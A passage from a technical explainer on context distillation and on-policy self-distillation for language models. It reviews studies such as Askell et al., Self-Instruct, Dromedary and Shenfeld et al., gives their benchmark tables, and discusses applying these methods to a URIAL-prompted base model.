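Suppose the only tokens that can follow "Why is the sky blue?" are "Sunlight", which begins an answer, and "Why", which begins another question. The model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% with the prompt, and 50% each without it. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Training changes the weights until the unprompted model also gives roughly 90% and 10%, which brings the divergence close to zero.

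The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them in this example gives 0.51. Forward KL, which puts the teacher first as above, mainly penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL mainly penalises it for giving probability to unlikely ones. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which trains a model to behave as if it had a written safety policy in its context, uses reverse KL because the student needs to avoid forbidden answers but doesn't need to learn every acceptable one.

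Askell and colleagues used existing text for X. Half was ordinary pretraining data and half was Stack Exchange questions, with the answers formatted as an assistant's replies. They ran their 52-billion-parameter model on each passage with the prompt in front and stored its 50 most probable tokens at every position. They then trained models of all sizes on these predictions, so only the largest model learned from its own prompted predictions, while the smaller ones learned from a better model.

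The trained models produced about as little toxic text as the prompted ones and did about as well on many of the alignment tests. Contractors preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, so the trained model seems slightly worse. Context distillation also worked better than fine-tuning on the prompt's text, but much of that advantage disappeared when both models were given two short conversations before the input.

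Training the unprompted model to match the prompted one frees the context space the prompt used, and a long conversation can't push the trained behaviour out of the context window. The model gains no knowledge beyond what it already had or what the prompt contains, because its training targets are its own predictions with the prompt.

### Fine-tuning on the prompted model's answers

A simpler method needs no stored probabilities. The prompted base model answers questions, and the developer then removes the prompt and trains the base model on the questions and answers with ordinary SFT.

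*Self-Instruct* (2022) used the base GPT-3 model to generate new instructions and answers, starting from 175 tasks written by people, and then trained the model on this generated data. Its score on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with written instructions, rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to that of an early InstructGPT model. Training on SuperNI's own training set gave 49.5, so GPT-3's own data produced most of the improvement that human data did, but not all of it.

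*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) is the case closest to URIAL. It prompted the base model LLaMA-65B with 16 principles and five demonstrations, each of which included "internal thoughts" before the answer. In one, the user asks who is president of the United States in 2025, and the assistant first notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that the principles on candour and dated knowledge apply.

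With this prompt, LLaMA-65B answered about 259,000 questions that it had also generated. Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on the questions and final answers, leaving out the principles, demonstrations and internal thoughts. People had written fewer than 300 lines for the whole process.

Sun and colleagues report that the trained model, Dromedary, did better on alignment benchmarks than the prompted model that had supplied its training answers. They suggest that training directly on good answers generalises better than prompting does. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models learned a broader habit from examples when trained on them than when shown them in the prompt.

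But the trained model's answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited a Wikipedia passage without answering the question. Sun and colleagues had to add another round of distillation, with a prompt that asked for detail. A URIAL teacher would probably cause the opposite problem, because the trained model would copy its greetings and numbered lists.

The same method can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *SALMON* (2023) first fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on answers produced with an improved version of Sun and colleagues' prompt, then trained it with rewards.

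The evidence against training a model on its own answers comes from GRAPE, the method that selects the most probable of several answers. To test whether they could extend the idea to answers from the model itself, Zhang, Dai and Peng fine-tuned a base model, used it to generate solutions, and trained a fresh base model on those solutions. They averaged the scores over coding and maths benchmarks.

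| Base model | Trained on the original answers | Trained on the copy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 15.1 |

On the MATH benchmark, the copy's solutions were worse training data in all four tests, by 1.7 to 6.7 points. Zhang, Dai and Peng attribute this to a loss of variety in the solutions. Mistakes in them may also have contributed, since the fine-tuned Mistral solved only about a fifth of the test problems.

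These results are weaker evidence against Sun and colleagues' approach than they seem, because they compare self-generated answers with good answers from other sources, including stronger models, and not with an untrained base model. GPT-3 and LLaMA-65B improved on their own untrained performance, which is much easier to beat. The teacher here was also a fine-tuned copy with no demonstrations in its prompt. Developers who can get better answers elsewhere should probably use them, at least for maths, but self-generated answers could still help those who can't.

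### Scoring the student's own answers

A student that trains on a teacher's finished answers doesn't learn what to do after its own mistakes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a student that makes a wrong step in a maths solution, after which the teacher's solution no longer shows how to continue. In the worst case, if a student makes mistakes at a small rate ε while imitating the teacher, its total error over T steps can grow in proportion to εT², so doubling the length of an answer could quadruple the total error.

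On-policy distillation avoids this by training on text that the student writes. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model with different contexts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, do it as follows:

1. The student receives a question without a demonstration and writes an answer.
2. The teacher receives the same question with a demonstration. It doesn't write an answer, but computes the probability of every possible next token at each position in the student's answer.
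3. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at each position.
4. The teacher's weights move a small distance towards the student's, and the process repeats with new questions.

The last step was a compromise between a teacher with frozen weights, which couldn't benefit from what the student had learned, and a teacher that always had the student's latest weights, which made training unstable.

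With reverse KL, the student's loss is the average of log p(y | x) − log p(y | d, x) over its own answers, where d is the demonstration. This is ICDPO's contrast score with its sign reversed, so training changes the student's weights so that it writes higher-scoring answers. The match is less close in practice, because Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with forward KL.

Unlike URIAL's demonstrations, each of theirs answers the same question that the student has to answer, and the prompt asks the teacher for a response of its own. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model was correct 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. The perfect score is unsurprising because the prompt contained the right answer, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's responses and found the reasoning sound in all of them.

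The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already fine-tuned as an assistant. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on chemistry questions, tool use or medical questions, then measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives the score on the new task, followed by the average on the general benchmarks.

| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
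| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then distillation from the original model | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| DFT (SFT reweighted to resemble on-policy training) | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Self-distillation gave the best results on every new task and caused the least forgetting. The difference was greatest on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions. SFT on chemistry lowered the model's IFEval score from 74.3 to 35.3, while self-distillation lowered it to 66.8. When the researchers trained one model on all three tasks in turn, the model kept its earlier skills with self-distillation, but with SFT it lost much of each skill once training on the next task began.

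The quality of the teacher explains only part of these results. On tool use, training the student on answers written by the same teacher beat ordinary SFT but did worse than having the teacher score the student's own answers. However, self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long.

This training can also add knowledge if the teacher's context contains it. Shenfeld and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model's training data didn't cover. They gave the teacher an article and the correct answer to each question about it. The student then got 89% of test questions fully right without the article, compared with 80% after SFT. The student got 75% when the teacher saw only the article, and scored even lower when the teacher saw only the answer.

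The student also learned to use the facts. It correctly answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, compared with 80% for SFT.

### Does the content of the demonstration matter?

For new facts, the teacher evidently needs the right content. Maths may be different, because a model can fail at a problem it already has the knowledge to solve. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues tested this in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) by giving the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and telling it in the prompt that the solution was not a hint.

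They used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which also had assistant training, although the paper calls them base models. Qwen3-8B averaged 20.4 across three sets of competition problems before training, 31.1 after training with solutions to the right problems, and 41.4 after training with solutions to other problems. Ichihara and colleagues then varied the teacher's context on Qwen3-4B. The table shows their results averaged over the same three sets.

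| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 18.7 |
| The solution to the same problem | 23.1 |
| Solutions to other maths problems | 26.1 |
| One fixed algebra problem and its solution | 28.5 |
| The same, with an error that changes the answer | 29.6 |
| A longer version of the fixed solution | 26.0 |
| Solved physics problems | 15.9 |
| Only the final answer to the same problem | 15.3 |
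| A fixed solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |

A single fixed example was enough, and it didn't have to be correct, which is encouraging for a fixed prompt like URIAL. But the example had to show substantial mathematics. When it was a physics problem or 1 + 1, training made the student worse.

In the last row, the teacher sees nothing extra, so it starts with the same predictions as the student. The student should have almost nothing to learn, yet its score fell nearly to zero. The training procedure apparently does some damage by itself, and a worked solution may help partly by preventing that damage, for example by showing the teacher where a solution ends. The student's responses averaged about 19,000 tokens after training with the 1 + 1 example, compared with 6,400 after training with the algebra example. Ichihara and colleagues trained each version only once, so the small advantage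 of the wrong solution over the correct one is probably due to chance.

In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the teacher's context relevant to the problem but removed most of its detail. A larger model reduced the full solution, which averaged 657 tokens, to the name of a strategy (39 tokens), a way of looking at the problem (25) or just the problem's category (18). Another version gave only the final answer. The scores are averages over the same three competitions.

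| What the teacher saw | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Way of looking at the problem | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The category contains almost no information about how to solve a problem, but it worked about as well as the full solution. Over three training runs, scores with the category averaged 1.0 point higher than with the full solution on the 4B model, 0.5 higher on the 8B model, and the same on the smallest. These differences are small, and each score is the best of eight checkpoints.

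Some of the improvement over no training may come from a mismatch in thinking mode rather than from the hints. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the teacher used Qwen3's thinking mode, which is designed for long reasoning, while the student had it switched off. Ichihara and colleagues found that with this mismatch, Qwen3-1.7B improved even when the teacher saw only the problem. In their own 4B and 8B experiments, they turned thinking mode off for both teacher and student, so those results are better evidence about the effect of a demonstration.

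Tian and colleagues also measured how much each context changed the teacher's predictions before training. The full solution changed the predictions most at every model size but produced the best student only at 1.7B. Contrast scores can therefore mislead when used to judge training signals, since a context can shift the probabilities a great deal without teaching the student much.

Together, the experiments suggest that the demonstration's content matters when the student lacks the facts, but that the behaviour a suitable example induces matters more when the student already partly has the skill. URIAL would depend on this induced behaviour, because its examples contain no information about the user's question.

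### How small can a self-taught model be?

Self-distillation relies on the model's ability to learn from its context, which is weaker in small models. On chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than SFT with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but beat SFT by 4 points with the 7-billion version and by 7 points with the 14-billion version.

Qwen3-1.7B nevertheless improved in both of the maths studies. The results are compatible because improving on an untrained model is easier than beating SFT on correct solutions, and the thinking-mode teacher also helped. The minimum model size therefore depends on the task, the model family and what else the developer could do with the same data.

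A larger model may also gain less from a prompt, because it already does what the prompt asks. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) used five fixed instructions for maths problems, such as to look for symmetry. They trained the prompted model with reinforcement learning and distilled its correct answers into the unprompted one. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by 5.0% relative to reinforcement learning alone, but didn't help Qwen3-4B.

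Dilkes and colleagues point out that the instructions hadn't enabled the 4B model to solve more problems, even with 256 attempts at each. They suggest checking before training whether the prompt enables the model to solve more problems. This check takes little compute and would also make sense for URIAL.

Most of the evidence on base models comes from much larger ones. The self-taught models of Askell and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and *Self-Instruct* had 52, 65 and 175 billion parameters, respectively. *REFINE-AF* (2025) had base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters generate their own training data, but its baseline was *Self-Instruct* on the same models, so the comparison shows which way of generating data is better but not whether a model of this size can usefully teach itself.

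A 7-billion-parameter base model could probably learn URIAL's style of answering, since the prompt already greatly improves Llama-2-7B's chat scores. It would have much less to learn about maths from the prompted model, because the prompt barely helps Llama-2-7B with maths.

On-policy training would be awkward for a base model because the student might respond to a question with more questions, and the teacher would then be scoring text that had already gone wrong. URIAL also changes few predictions after the first words of an answer, so most positions would provide little training signal.

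Shenfeld and colleagues ran into a related problem. Their students began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", copied from a teacher whose prompt included a text. They fixed this by ignoring the first few tokens during training. With URIAL, that fix would remove most of what the student could learn from the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it hard to teach a model a very different way of responding, such as reasoning step by step when it normally doesn't.

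Sun and colleagues' method looks like the better first experiment. The URIAL-prompted base model would answer a large set of questions, and a fresh copy of the base model would train on those answers without the prompt. Follow-up questions would be a good test because URIAL does badly on them. If the trained copy handled them better than the prompted model, it would have learned something more general than the prompt's pattern.
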